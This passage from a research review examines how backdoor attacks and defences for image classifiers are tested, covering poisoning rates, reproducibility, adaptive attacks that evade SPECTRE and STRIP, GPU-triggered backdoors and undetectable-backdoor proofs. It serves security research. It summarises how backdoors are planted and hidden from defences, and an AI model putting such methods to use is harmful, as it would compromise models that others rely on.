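| CLBD (backdoor) | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| HTBD (backdoor) | 26% | 50% | 53% |

CP was the best attack on the smallest set and the worst on the largest, while CLBD went from worst to best. Two papers could both report results "at 1%" and reach opposite conclusions about which attack is stronger.

The reversal depends partly on the baselines. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test under their common transfer rules, CLBD's success rate never rose above 5%, while CP's still ranged from 33% with 25 altered images to 4% with 500.

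Changing the share of altered examples in a training set of fixed size can also change which attack works best. Under the transfer rules, with 2,500 training images and a known network, CP beat FC by 33% to 22% when each altered 25 images, but FC beat CP by 93% to 49% when each altered 250. Papers should therefore report both the number and the share of altered examples. Researchers have since raised the same issue for language models.

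A higher poisoning rate does not always make a test harder for a defence. Wu and colleagues ran ABL against LC, a clean-label attack, on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 5%, none of the 500 low-loss images that ABL selected for unlearning contained the trigger, but at 10%, all 500 did. The higher rate had widened the gap in loss between the poisoned and clean images, which made the poisoned ones easier to identify.

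A 10% poisoning rate is extreme for a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, because it means altering every image in the target class, which few real attackers could do.

Wu and colleagues saw a similar effect with fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse. As the poisoning rate increased from 0.1% to 10%, the attack success rate (ASR) after these defences first rose and then fell sharply. Before fine-tuning, the backdoored model correctly classified 99% of the clean images used for it at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. They suggest that fine-tuning therefore hardly changed the model at 5%, but changed its weights more at 10% and disturbed the backdoor.

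Defences that filter out suspicious data or inputs show the opposite trend. The figures below are averages over several attacks and networks in Abad and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100. Spectral Signatures removes suspicious training images, and Scale-Up screens inputs once the model is in use. PDB acts during training, as does Trap and Replace.

| ASR after the defence, by poisoning rate | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
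|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% |
| Scale-Up | 48.6% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 84.3% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 33.2% | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| PDB | 34.3% | 36.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 17.5% |

Both trends can be real. ABL needs to find only a few hundred altered images to learn from, which is easier when there are more of them, but a filter has to catch nearly all of them. Suppose a filter removes 95% of the altered images in a training set of 50,000. If the attacker alters 0.5% of the set, or 250 images, about 12 get through. If the attacker alters 20%, or 10,000 images, 500 get through, which is enough for many attacks. Wu and colleagues also found that ASR usually rose with the poisoning rate for defences that filter training data, and gave much the same reason.

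This reasoning doesn't apply to Scale-Up, which leaves the training data alone. Its rise may just mean that the attacks get stronger with more poisoned data.

Some of the falls in the table are also less impressive than they look. One of the attacks, Narcissus, keeps labels correct and so can't alter more than 1% of CIFAR-100, which is why the averages at 5% and 20% leave it out. Narcissus is hard to stop, and NAD and PDB did much better against simple triggers, so part of their improvement between 1% and 5% probably comes from excluding it. Trap and Replace improved mainly between 0.5% and 1%, where the averages cover the same attacks.

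### The defender's clean data

A defender's resources can vary as much as an attacker's, even when papers describe them in the same words. The "small clean dataset" that most repair methods require can come from many places. In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested seven defences against seven attacks, using clean images from different sources.

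For CIFAR-10, they trained models on 95% of the training images and reserved the other 5%. They gave the defender the same amount of data each time, from one of five sources: clean images the model had been trained on, the reserved images, images with altered brightness, synthetic images from a generative model, or ImageNet pictures shrunk to the right size. The table shows the models' clean accuracy after the BadNets attack and each of five defences.

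| Clean accuracy after the defence | Reserved | Altered brightness | Synthetic | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM (a refined form of fine-tuning) | 90.20% | 89.72% | 87.82% | 79.66% |
| ANP (pruning) | 89.03% | 86.91% | 88.44% | 82.74% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.72% | 88.23% | 86.19% | 76.42% |
| NPD (adds a small corrective layer) | 87.85% | 87.58% | 87.30% | 84.33% |
| SAU (unlearns simulated triggers) | 86.79% | 87.58% | 88.50% | 79.87% |

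FT-SAM ranked first of the five defences with reserved images and fourth with external ones, while NPD rose from fourth to first. ASR was below 4% in every case, so a paper that reported only ASR would not have shown these changes in ranking.

The damage was much worse on Tiny ImageNet. With synthetic images, FT-SAM cut BadNets' attack success rate to 0.04% but left the model with a clean accuracy of 15.39%. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a common network trained normally on that dataset scored about 58%.

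Fine-tuning on images from the training set preserved accuracy best but did little to remove the Blended attack. Unseen images removed it more effectively, and Wei and colleagues think this is because training on them moves the weights further from their backdoored starting point. They list BackdoorBench among the works that take the defender's clean images from the training set, so its results probably overstate how much accuracy a defender with other data would keep.

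Wei and colleagues also propose a remedy, which slightly adjusts the clean images to suit the model, so they had some interest in showing that the problem is serious. Their detailed comparison of sources covers only BadNets. Still, a loss of 12 points for plain fine-tuning is too large to dismiss, and other researchers have accepted the general point. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) cite Wei and colleagues' paper and Abad and colleagues' survey as evidence that a defence's measured results depend on the test's protocol and assumptions as well as on the method.

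### Real attackers differ too

Standardisation has a drawback, because some of the variety in threat models reflects the variety of real attackers. A company that downloads a model faces different threats from one that collects pictures from the web. If everyone tested against the same attacker, researchers would learn very little about the others.

The best available evidence on which threat models are realistic comes from practitioners. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that every threat model they examined, including those for backdoors, occurs in practice, but some are much more common than others.

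Only 6.6% of respondents said that outsiders could access their training data, while 71.6% said they couldn't. A backdoor attacker usually has to reach both the training data and the model's inputs, and 4.7% allowed outsiders access to both. But 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, so researchers have good reason to study attackers who supply a model as well as those who alter data.

The amounts of data that attackers alter in papers match practice much less closely. Grosse and colleagues took their figures for these amounts from *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022), a review of more than 100 papers on poisoning. In 20 of its 32 backdoor papers, the attacker altered 10–30% of the training data, and in the other 12 less than 10%. But few practitioners drew 10–30% of their data from public sources. Many drew none, and others drew a much larger share.

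These figures are only a rough guide, because Grosse and colleagues found respondents through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and about a fifth of them skipped the question about public data. More importantly, one attacker can alter only part of the data that comes from public sources. Schwarzschild and colleagues looked at the first 100 Google Images results for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and no single website supplied more than 14 of them. They also point out that in a dataset with 1,000 classes, a clean-label attacker who altered 10% of one class would have altered only 0.01% of the whole. Even the common test rates of 1% and 5% may therefore be higher than someone who can only plant pictures on the web could achieve.

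New attacks can also fall outside the categories that a standard would set. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that is triggered by the graphics processor (GPU) running the model, rather than by anything in the input.

The attack exploits rounding. GPUs of different types add numbers in different orders, so their results differ slightly. In one example, a calculation whose exact answer is 1 gave 0.99999994 on one GPU and 0.99999905 on another. The attacker adjusts the model's weights until a chosen image lies almost exactly on the border between two classes. They then reorder some weights or flip a few bits, trying variants until rounding makes the two GPUs put the image in different classes. A company might check the image on its development machines, see the right answer, and get the wrong one in production.

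Möller and colleagues report success rates of over 94% for every combination of model and GPUs except one pair of set-ups that produced identical results for one of the models. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

As in more familiar threat models, the victim takes a finished model from somebody else. But there is no poisoning rate to report and no trigger pattern for Neural Cleanse to search for. Möller and colleagues also measure success differently from the usual ASR. For each pair of GPUs, they made 100 separate attempts, each with one chosen image and a fresh copy of the model, and counted how many worked.

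Fine-tuning removed most of these backdoors. After a single training step on clean data, 6% of them survived in a vision transformer, 0.3% in a ResNet and none in a third network. These figures aren't comparable with the ASR of about 17% that BadNets had after fine-tuning in the NAD paper, because they are percentages of backdoors, while ASR is a percentage of images.

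## The view that earlier methods are too hard to reproduce

Wu and colleagues' third explanation for narrow testing is that it is often difficult to get an old attack or defence to work in a new set-up. If this explanation is right, researchers compare their work with few earlier methods because each comparison takes a lot of effort, and they pick the methods that take the least.

### What it takes to run an earlier method

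Suppose a researcher wants to compare a new defence with one from 2021. They need the older defence's code, or they have to write their own from the paper's description. They have to install the library versions that the original code used, which may no longer be available. Then they have to connect the old defence to their own networks, datasets and attacks, choose its hyperparameters and find a computer with enough memory. Before using the results, they should repeat an experiment from the original paper to check that the defence works as well as it did there.

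Any of these steps can fail. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, tried to run the code from machine learning papers at four leading security conferences, which took them an estimated eight person-years. Their most common problem was outdated or unspecified software. Some code from as late as 2022 needed an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, that standard tools would no longer install. Other authors had left out files or had written code that called missing functions. One collection had more than 70 files and no instructions. Another program ran but printed only "DONE!", although the paper claimed a gain in performance.

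Complexity can make backdoor methods even harder to reproduce. The methods that Wu and colleagues left out of BackdoorBench had several steps, some of which relied on a third party's algorithm or on a rule of thumb.

A method can also work in one test and fail in another. Abad and colleagues found that the defence Unicorn needed modification to work on greyscale images. Three other defences, Compatibility Clustering, AIBD and PDB, did not always finish within ten hours.

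Failures to reproduce an old defence may do the most harm when nobody notices them. A researcher knows that something is wrong if the defence crashes, but if it runs and works badly because of a set-up mistake, it just looks like a weak baseline. The researcher has little reason to look for the mistake, because a weak baseline makes the new defence look better.

### How much code is available, and how much of it runs

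About 80% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' survey come with source code, a much higher share than in security research generally, as the table shows. The 8% in the table's first row is calculated from the counts in the 2023 study. The second row comes from *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025).

| Papers examined | Papers with code | Share of that code that ran | Papers with reproduced results |
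|---|---|---|---|
| 744 machine learning papers at four leading security conferences, 2013–2022 | 40% | 44% | 8% |
| 2,009 papers at four applied security conferences, 2013–2023 | 29% | 35% | 3.9% |
| 183 backdoor defences, 2018–2025 | about 80% | not measured | not measured |

The first two rows understate what a determined researcher could reproduce. In both studies, the team gave up on code that did not run after an hour of work. In the 2023 study, they also stopped training after ten hours, even if the original training had taken months. Someone who needs a particular baseline would try for longer.

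Code for backdoor defences probably also runs more often than these figures suggest, because most of it is fairly recent and uses public datasets such as CIFAR-10. But nobody seems to have measured how often it runs. Abad and colleagues considered only defences with public code that ran, and don't report how many they rejected.

Code is probably easier to find than it was. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) collected records of 2,268 papers from the same four leading security conferences for 2023–2025 and obtained code for 1,388 of them. The study was not designed to measure how many authors release code, so this is only a rough sign of progress.

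To make research easier to reproduce, conferences have set up committees that check the code and data, known as artifacts, that authors submit with accepted papers. USENIX Security introduced one in 2020. Of the 114 papers whose authors submitted artifacts in 2022, 65 earned the badge for reproduced results. Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in the share of papers with code after 2020 (p = 0.068), though code that the committee had checked seemed to work more often.

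Their 2025 study gives stronger evidence on that second point. At ACSAC, one of the applied conferences, code that the committee had checked was significantly more likely to run. At WiSec, which introduced a committee in the same year, the code was about as good as at two conferences without one. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) adds that the badges for working and reusable code certify only that the code can produce results. Authors could still have taken their published numbers from a different, more favourable run.

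### Why missing code doesn't explain the small number of baselines

By 2025, a researcher with a new defence could choose from 147 earlier ones in Abad and colleagues' survey. If 80% of these had code, and 44% of that code ran, about 50 would be usable. Many of those would assume a different threat model or do a different job, but even if only one in four were suitable, the researcher would have about 12 baselines, twice as many as papers usually include.

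The 44% comes from a broader set of papers, so this calculation is only rough. But it suggests that researchers could include more baselines than they do, and that the effort of setting up each one matters more than whether it can be done. Wu and colleagues implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences, but the purpose of their project was to build a library. For someone trying to publish a new defence, a week spent repairing an old one takes time away from that work.

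Difficulty better explains *which* methods researchers choose. Abad and colleagues write that a lack of clear guidelines often leads researchers to "rely on simple or easy-to-implement baselines". This fits the continued popularity of BadNets and other old methods, which the pace of research does not explain well. Widely used old methods are likely to have tested code and known settings.

The same preference affects projects meant to correct narrow tests. Wu and colleagues left out the difficult methods, and Abad and colleagues prioritised defences with standard interfaces and few software dependencies. Both choices are sensible, since including a badly reimplemented method would be worse than leaving it out. But the results therefore describe the methods that are easy to run, which may differ from the rest.

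Leaving out methods with many steps could make the field look weaker than it is, if those methods are stronger than simple ones. It could also make the field look better than it is, if they are fragile and work only when their authors run them. It is hard to say which is true without reimplementing these methods and comparing their results with those of the easier ones.

Failed runs can distort a comparison in the same way. If a defence finishes only on small datasets and its average leaves out the failures, it gets credit for the easy tests without being penalised for failing the hard ones. Abad and colleagues handle this fairly well by leaving gaps in their results where a defence failed, but a reader who looks only at the averages could still miss the problem.

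### Unstated and sensitive settings

Reproducing a method requires knowing which settings to use, as well as having code that runs. In the 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues found that 312 of the 744 papers fully described their models' hyperparameters, 165 described some of them and 267 described none. If a paper has code, the default values in it can fill some of these gaps.

This matters more for some methods than others. Wu and colleagues varied one important hyperparameter in each of several defences, testing them against the BadNets and Blended attacks on CIFAR-10 with one network and a 5% poisoning rate.

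Defences that prune neurons were the most sensitive to their settings. For ANP, CLP and EP, the pruning setting very strongly affected both ASR and clean accuracy. This makes sense because a defence that removes too few neurons leaves the backdoor in place, and one that removes too many also damages the model's normal behaviour. ABL and I-BAU, which make the model unlearn suspected triggers, were much less sensitive.

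NAD had a different problem, which was its sensitivity to the setting that controls how strongly the model is pushed to imitate the teacher. Wu and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell severely when this setting was high, and that NAD no longer stopped the Blended attack when it was low. A researcher could therefore make NAD look destructive or useless by changing only this setting. This may be why the NAD paper used a different value for each attack.

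An attack's success also depends on its settings. The clean-label attack LC has a setting for how visible the trigger is, and its success rate dropped sharply when Wu and colleagues set it below 0.2. Someone testing a new defence could choose such a value by accident and conclude that the defence had stopped the attack.

### Default or tuned settings

Researchers disagree about how to handle baselines this sensitive. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default values in its official code, which they call the only "fair (and realistic)" option. They concede that using the defaults probably made several defences look worse than they are.

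The argument for using default settings is that a real defender can't tune a defence properly. To find the setting with the lowest ASR, the defender would need images with the attacker's trigger, and anyone who had those would already know a lot about the attack. The defender can measure clean accuracy, but can't tell from it whether the backdoor is gone. Abad and colleagues found that the original authors mostly chose their settings by experiment and gave no clear method for choosing them in a new situation. If a defence works only with settings that nobody could have picked in advance, users should know that.

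On the other hand, comparing defences at their default values favours those whose original tests resembled the comparison, because the original authors usually chose the defaults for a particular dataset, network and attack. ABL, for example, typically makes the model unlearn 1% of the training images. If the attacker has altered only 0.5%, at least half of the unlearned images are clean. ABL could then do badly because of a setting that a user might reasonably have changed.

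Both sides can agree that researchers shouldn't tune their own method and leave the baselines at their default settings. Suppose two defences are equally good, and changing the settings moves ASR up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher tries ten settings of their own defence and reports the best result, but runs the baseline once. If the variation is normally distributed, the best of ten results will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the mean, so the new defence will seem to beat the baseline by nearly 8 points.

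This can happen even when researchers are honest, because they naturally try many settings while developing a method and know their own method much better than anyone else's.

Abad and colleagues recommend using default settings for all the defences in a comparison, or "the same tuning effort" for each. Equal effort is hard to define, because ten attempts may be plenty to tune one hyperparameter but far too few to tune five. A new defence also has no default until its authors choose one, which they may do after seeing the results. Researchers could instead give each defence the same computing time, choose its settings on one group of attacks and report its results on another.

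### Chance

Even with the right code and settings, a second run can give a different result. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested attacks in separate trials, each of which either succeeded or failed. If an attack succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of $N$ trials, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathcal{E} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{N}}.$$

The measured rate will be within one standard error of the true rate about two-thirds of the time, and within two about 95% of the time. A researcher needs four times as many trials to halve the standard error.

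Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for each attack, far more than the original papers had used. The table shows the formula's results for both numbers of trials, based on the success rates from Schwarzschild and colleagues' baseline tests.

| Attack | Success rate over 100 trials | Standard error with 100 trials | Trials in the original paper | Standard error with that many trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
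| FC (no trigger) | 92% | 2.7 points | 30 | 5.0 points |
| CP (no trigger) | 88% | 3.2 points | 50 | 4.6 points |
| HTBD (backdoor) | 69% | 4.6 points | 10 | 14.6 points |

With ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 69% could easily score 50% or 90%. The formula is also unreliable when there are very few failures. When Schwarzschild and colleagues saw fewer than five successes or failures, they therefore used $\hat{p} = 1/2$, the value that gives the largest possible error. With 30 trials and a success rate of 92%, one would expect only two or three failures, so this rule would give an error of 9 points instead of 5.

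A comparison of two attacks is less certain than either result alone, because both results contain errors. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For FC and HTBD with 100 trials each, it is 5.4 points, so the 23-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. With the original 30 and 10 trials, it would be 15.4 points, and the same gap could well be due to chance. The 4-point difference between FC and CP could also be due to chance, even after 100 trials.

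Tests of backdoor defences can look much more precise than this. An experimenter who measures ASR on 9,000 triggered images can put $N = 9{,}000$ into the formula and get an error of about half a point at most. But that error reflects only the choice of test images. All 9,000 results come from a single model, and training with another seed might have produced a very different one.

Repeated runs by Abad and colleagues suggest that this second kind of variation is often large. They ran each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, with a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them. For those defences, a single reported run is weak evidence of the ASR that another run would produce.

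Abad and colleagues' results come from a single test at a low poisoning rate, where chance probably matters more than usual. Wu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which images to alter and found that the choice clearly affected several attacks at a 1% poisoning rate but made little difference at 10%. Some of the variation in Abad and colleagues' results may therefore come from the attack rather than the defences.

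Chance also makes it harder to tell whether a reimplementation is correct. If the original paper gives an ASR of 5% from one run, and a researcher gets 20%, they can't know whether they made a mistake or were unlucky. If the paper gave the average and standard deviation of several runs, the researcher could check their result against those. But ten runs take ten times as long as one, so this is hardest for researchers with the least computing power.

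### Whether coding agents have made this easier

Much of the work of reproducing earlier methods is programming, which AI coding agents now do well. An agent that could reliably rebuild old methods would remove most of this obstacle to broader tests. Published measurements so far are encouraging but mixed, and cover several different tasks.

The easiest task is to install and run code that already exists. Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, gave an agent the paper, the code and any instructions. The agent typed commands into an isolated system, read the error messages and kept trying until the program ran or it had nothing left to try. On papers from Olszewski and colleagues' 2023 study, it succeeded with 28% of the artifacts that people had managed to run. This result was published in March 2026, and newer models may well do better.

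Building a method from the paper alone should be harder, but agents have done it in a small test. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* describes 12 runs on four scientific machine learning papers. The agent had to list each paper's claims as targets and record evidence for each target, and it matched all 158. The runs still differed in how closely their numbers agreed with the papers and how the agent divided each paper into targets. Four papers are too few to show how often this would work elsewhere.

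The largest test took place in July and August 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, invited people to use coding agents to reproduce papers from that year's ICML conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced.

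The speed is impressive, given that Olszewski and colleagues needed about eight person-years for a third as many papers. But the papers averaged 16 claims each, so verifying one claim is a low bar. Separate teams also reached conflicting results for 242 papers, so a single attempt by an agent isn't reliable enough to settle whether a method works. Abid mentions missing artifacts and tests at limited scale, which suggests some of the old obstacles remain.

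There seem to be no separate figures for backdoor methods, or for how many hours an agent saves a researcher adding an old defence to a new comparison. Agents can't recover a hyperparameter that nobody wrote down, but they can easily try many values. This could make comparisons fairer if researchers also use agents to tune the baselines, but less fair if they use them only for their own method.

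## The view that defences face attackers who do not adapt

Even if coding agents could run every published attack, those attacks would all be older than the defence under test, and the people who wrote them did not know how it would work. A real attacker might know, because researchers publish their defences and usually the code as well. On this view, tests are insufficient mainly because they leave out attackers who have this knowledge.

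Every defence relies on an assumption about backdoors, such as ABL's assumption that the loss on poisoned examples falls unusually fast. If a defence stops ten older attacks, the test shows only that those ten fit its assumption. Other attacks might not, and the people who designed the ten may have had no reason to make them violate the assumption.

Testing a defence against a larger set of fixed attacks can reveal more failures, but it can't verify that the defence is secure. A claim of security covers every attack that the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of yet. Testing a sample works well when future cases resemble the sample, but attackers choose whatever works, which may be unlike any earlier attack.

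### What happened when one assumption failed

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its internal features, before its last layer picks a class. In a backdoored model, the poisoned images in the target class usually have different features from the real members of that class, so the two groups form separate clusters. One likely reason is that the model learns a very strong signal for the trigger, because that signal has to override everything else in the image.

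Several defences, including activation clustering, rely on this separation. They train a model on the suspect data, examine the features of each class, remove the images that look poisoned and train again. Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the features vary most and removes the images furthest along it. SCAn tests whether two groups describe the features of a class better than one. SPECTRE refines Spectral Signatures with statistics that a few extreme values can't easily distort.

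*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) presents two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, that make the features of poisoned and clean images overlap by altering only data. Earlier attacks had done this only by controlling the training, so they would be an unfair test of defences designed for attackers who can alter only data.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The middle columns give the share of poisoned images that each defence removed.

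| Attack | ASR, no defence | Activation clustering | Spectral Signatures | SCAn | SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 100% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.8% |
| Blended | 89.0% | 0% | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% | 5.7% |
| Input-Aware | 97.5% | 30.6% | 87.8% | 62.9% | 99.8% | 7.7% |
| ISSBA (a different faint trigger for each image) | 95.3% | 0% | 63.5% | 91.8% | 100% | 1.0% |
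| CL (clean-label) | 93.6% | 33.3% | 94.4% | 66.7% | 100% | 1.6% |
| TaCT (works only on images from certain classes) | 96.5% | 33.1% | 62.9% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Adap-Blend (adaptive) | 76.5% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch (adaptive) | 97.5% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisoned images in all six older attacks, but only 6.9% and 0% in the two adaptive attacks. Tests on the older attacks alone would have made it look almost perfect.

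The other three defences are weaker evidence that adaptive attackers matter, because at least one older attack still had an ASR above 85% against each of them. Activation clustering and SCAn removed none of the images poisoned by Blended, which dates from 2017. A broader test with old attacks would have revealed the weaknesses of these three, and only SPECTRE's weakness took an adaptive attacker to reveal.

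The results also complicate the advice to test against recent attacks. Qi and colleagues used a silhouette score, which is higher when the clusters separate more clearly. Of the six non-adaptive attacks, Blended had the lowest score, 0.26, although researchers usually consider some attacks newer than Blended to be stealthier. The adaptive attacks scored 0.11 and 0.09.

Hiding the separation has drawbacks for the attacker. Adap-Blend succeeded less often than Blended even without a defence. Each attack in the table used 150 images to plant the backdoor, but Adap-Blend altered another 150 to help hide it, and Adap-Patch another 300. The adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect when they used 1,000 images to plant the backdoor. But using few images was not enough to evade SPECTRE, which still removed 84% of the poisoned images when Blended used only 50.

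Someone who already knew which images were poisoned could also still see some separation between their features and those of clean images. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only data could remove this separation completely. A better defence of the same type might therefore catch these two attacks, but it would need its own adaptive test.

### TrojanZoo's tests

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, made this criticism two years before BackdoorBench appeared. They introduced a shared library, which by a 2022 revision had eight attacks and 14 defences, and they had three complaints about existing evaluations:

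- Most studies use few attacks and defences, and only simple scores.
- Different studies use different triggers, datasets and networks, so readers can't compare the results.
- Tests of defences often assume an attacker who does nothing to get around them.

Wu and colleagues later made complaints similar to the first two. The third complaint is different because neither more comparisons nor a common set-up would address it. Pang and colleagues note that TrojAI, a contest with over 10,000 backdoored models, can't be used to test adaptive attacks because its attacks are fixed.

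To test the third complaint, they took one strong attack, IMC, and adapted it to four defences of different types. IMC adjusts the trigger and the model together, so it assumes an attacker who supplies the finished model. The four defences were:

- Manifold projection (MP) compresses and rebuilds each input image in order to blur any trigger.
- Adversarial retraining trains the model to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs.
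- STRIP screens incoming inputs by mixing them with other images.
- ABS searches the model for neurons that push predictions unusually strongly towards one class.

The adapted attack did better than the ordinary one against all four defences. With a trigger six pixels wide, adapting the attack raised its success rate against MP by 80% and lowered STRIP's detection rate for triggered inputs by more than 85 percentage points.

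The MP figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's main tests, in which MP lowered the ordinary attack's success rate only from 100% to 84%, though different trigger settings may explain the discrepancy. The conclusion that "most existing defenses are potentially evadable" is plausible, but testing four defences with one basic attack shows only that those four had the weakness.

The STRIP result is more convincing because STRIP had done extremely well against the ordinary attack, catching 99% of IMC's triggered inputs in the main tests while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. A researcher could easily have concluded from this that STRIP stops even sophisticated attacks.

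### Passing a hard test and failing an easy one

In the same tests, STRIP caught only 7% of the inputs with a BadNets trigger. Flagging 5% of all inputs at random would have caught 5% of them. BadNets is the simplest attack in the library, yet STRIP caught nearly every input from one of the strongest attacks.

This makes sense because STRIP can detect a trigger only if it still controls the prediction after another image has been mixed in, and IMC's optimised trigger is strong enough to do that. A stronger attack can be easier to detect, so researchers can't rank attacks from easy to hard and test only the hardest.

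Abad and colleagues also argue that defences can fail in simple conditions, citing compatibility clustering, the 2023 defence that failed against BadNets. This is a weaker example because the defence also did badly on average across attacks on CIFAR-100, with an attack success rate between 56% and 95% depending on the poisoning rate. It is more an example of a poor defence than of one that passes hard tests and fails easy ones.

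Their recommendation that tests include simple attacks as well as worst-case and adaptive ones still follows from the STRIP result. They write that considering an adaptive attacker "alone does not suffice". They also suggest choosing attacks that are hard to notice in different ways. Adap-Blend is well hidden in a model's features but not in the image, while WaNet is the reverse. Only nine of the 183 papers in their survey report any measure of how well an attack is hidden.

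### How common adaptive tests are

Of the surveyed defence papers, 58% consider an adaptive attacker. Abad and colleagues put the share at about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences. Some of these papers may discuss an adaptive attacker without testing one seriously, but the survey doesn't report how many.

The 12-point gap between the two kinds of conference could also have arisen by chance, even if papers at both were equally likely to consider an adaptive attacker. The sample has 133 papers from AI conferences and 48 from security conferences, so the gap is only about one and a half times its standard error.

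If the 58% figure is right, a complete lack of adaptive attackers can be the problem in at most 42% of the papers. The rest may have used weak adaptive tests, but nobody seems to have measured the quality of such tests for backdoor defences.

Abad and colleagues write in their survey's introduction that they re-evaluated defences against "adaptive, stealthy attacks", but the five attacks they list are all published methods, and they don't describe changing them to suit each defence. Their results are good evidence that defences fail on other datasets and triggers, but provide little evidence about attackers who adapt.

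### Objections to requiring adaptive tests

Adaptive tests are hard to standardise, which is one objection to requiring them in every paper. Each defence needs a newly designed attack, and Pang and colleagues had to design four. If adaptive attacks succeed 10% of the time against one defence and 40% against another, the first defence may be better, or its attacker may have had less skill or time, so these numbers alone can't reliably rank the defences.

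The people who develop a defence usually also design the adaptive attack used to test it. A weak attack makes the defence look strong, just as a badly tuned baseline does, and even honest researchers may stop after a few attack ideas have failed.

Researchers who seriously try to anticipate adaptive attackers can still miss later attacks. In 2018, Liu and colleagues designed an attack against plain pruning and added fine-tuning to stop it. In TrojanZoo's tests, the resulting defence, Fine-Pruning, lowered the success rate of BadNets by 83 percentage points but that of IMC by only 27. Tests by outsiders, such as Qi and colleagues, help because outsiders have no reason to want the defence to succeed.

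A defence that stops only known attacks can also be useful. SPECTRE cut the ASR of all six older attacks to below 8% while wrongly removing only 0.2% of the clean images. Such a defence would help a company whose likely attackers download published code and run it unchanged. It would also force more capable attackers to make trade-offs to avoid detection, such as altering more images or succeeding less often.

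This is a good reason to use such a defence, but it doesn't justify claiming that the defence is secure in general. The benefit may also shrink over time. Qi and colleagues published their code, so an attacker no longer needs to work out how to get past SPECTRE.

### Why a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature

A stronger version of this view is that for some backdoors, no test would be good enough. One argument for it, from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), is that nobody can tell a trigger in training data from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

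Researchers pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained model then tended to classify other pictures as cats when a hat was added. But a dataset could contain many cats in hats without any attacker, and a detector given only the data would have no basis for distinguishing the two cases. The researchers also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on unaltered ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball", which works like a backdoor although nobody planted it.

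Every defence that looks for backdoors in data must therefore assume something more, and an attacker can try to violate the assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues give these examples:

| What the defence assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have separate features | The attacker hides the separation |
| The trigger has a certain size or shape | The trigger is larger but looks natural, like a hat |
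| Poisoned examples don't help the model classify clean ones | Some clean-label attacks leave examples that do help |
| Common features are enough for an accurate model | The model also needs features that few examples contain |

Their own defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature $\phi$ as

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

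where $g_\phi(k)$ is how well models do, on average, on examples with the feature when exactly $k$ training examples have it. A feature is strong if one more example makes a large difference. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data.

One argument for assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature is that, if it weren't, another feature would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the attacker's first. This is sensible if the aim is to find the feature that most easily controls the model. It is less helpful to a victim who wants to know whether someone tampered with the data, because the strongest feature could be harmless.

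The argument rules out a detector that works without assumptions, but not one that has good outside information, such as a trusted copy of the data or a record of who supplied each picture.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The other argument is a mathematical proof about finished models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor and then sells customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. They ask whether the bank could discover the backdoor by examining the model.

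A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient test can tell a backdoored model $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained one $h$. For every such test $D$, which outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, the difference

$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde{h})=1] - \Pr[D(h)=1]\right|$$

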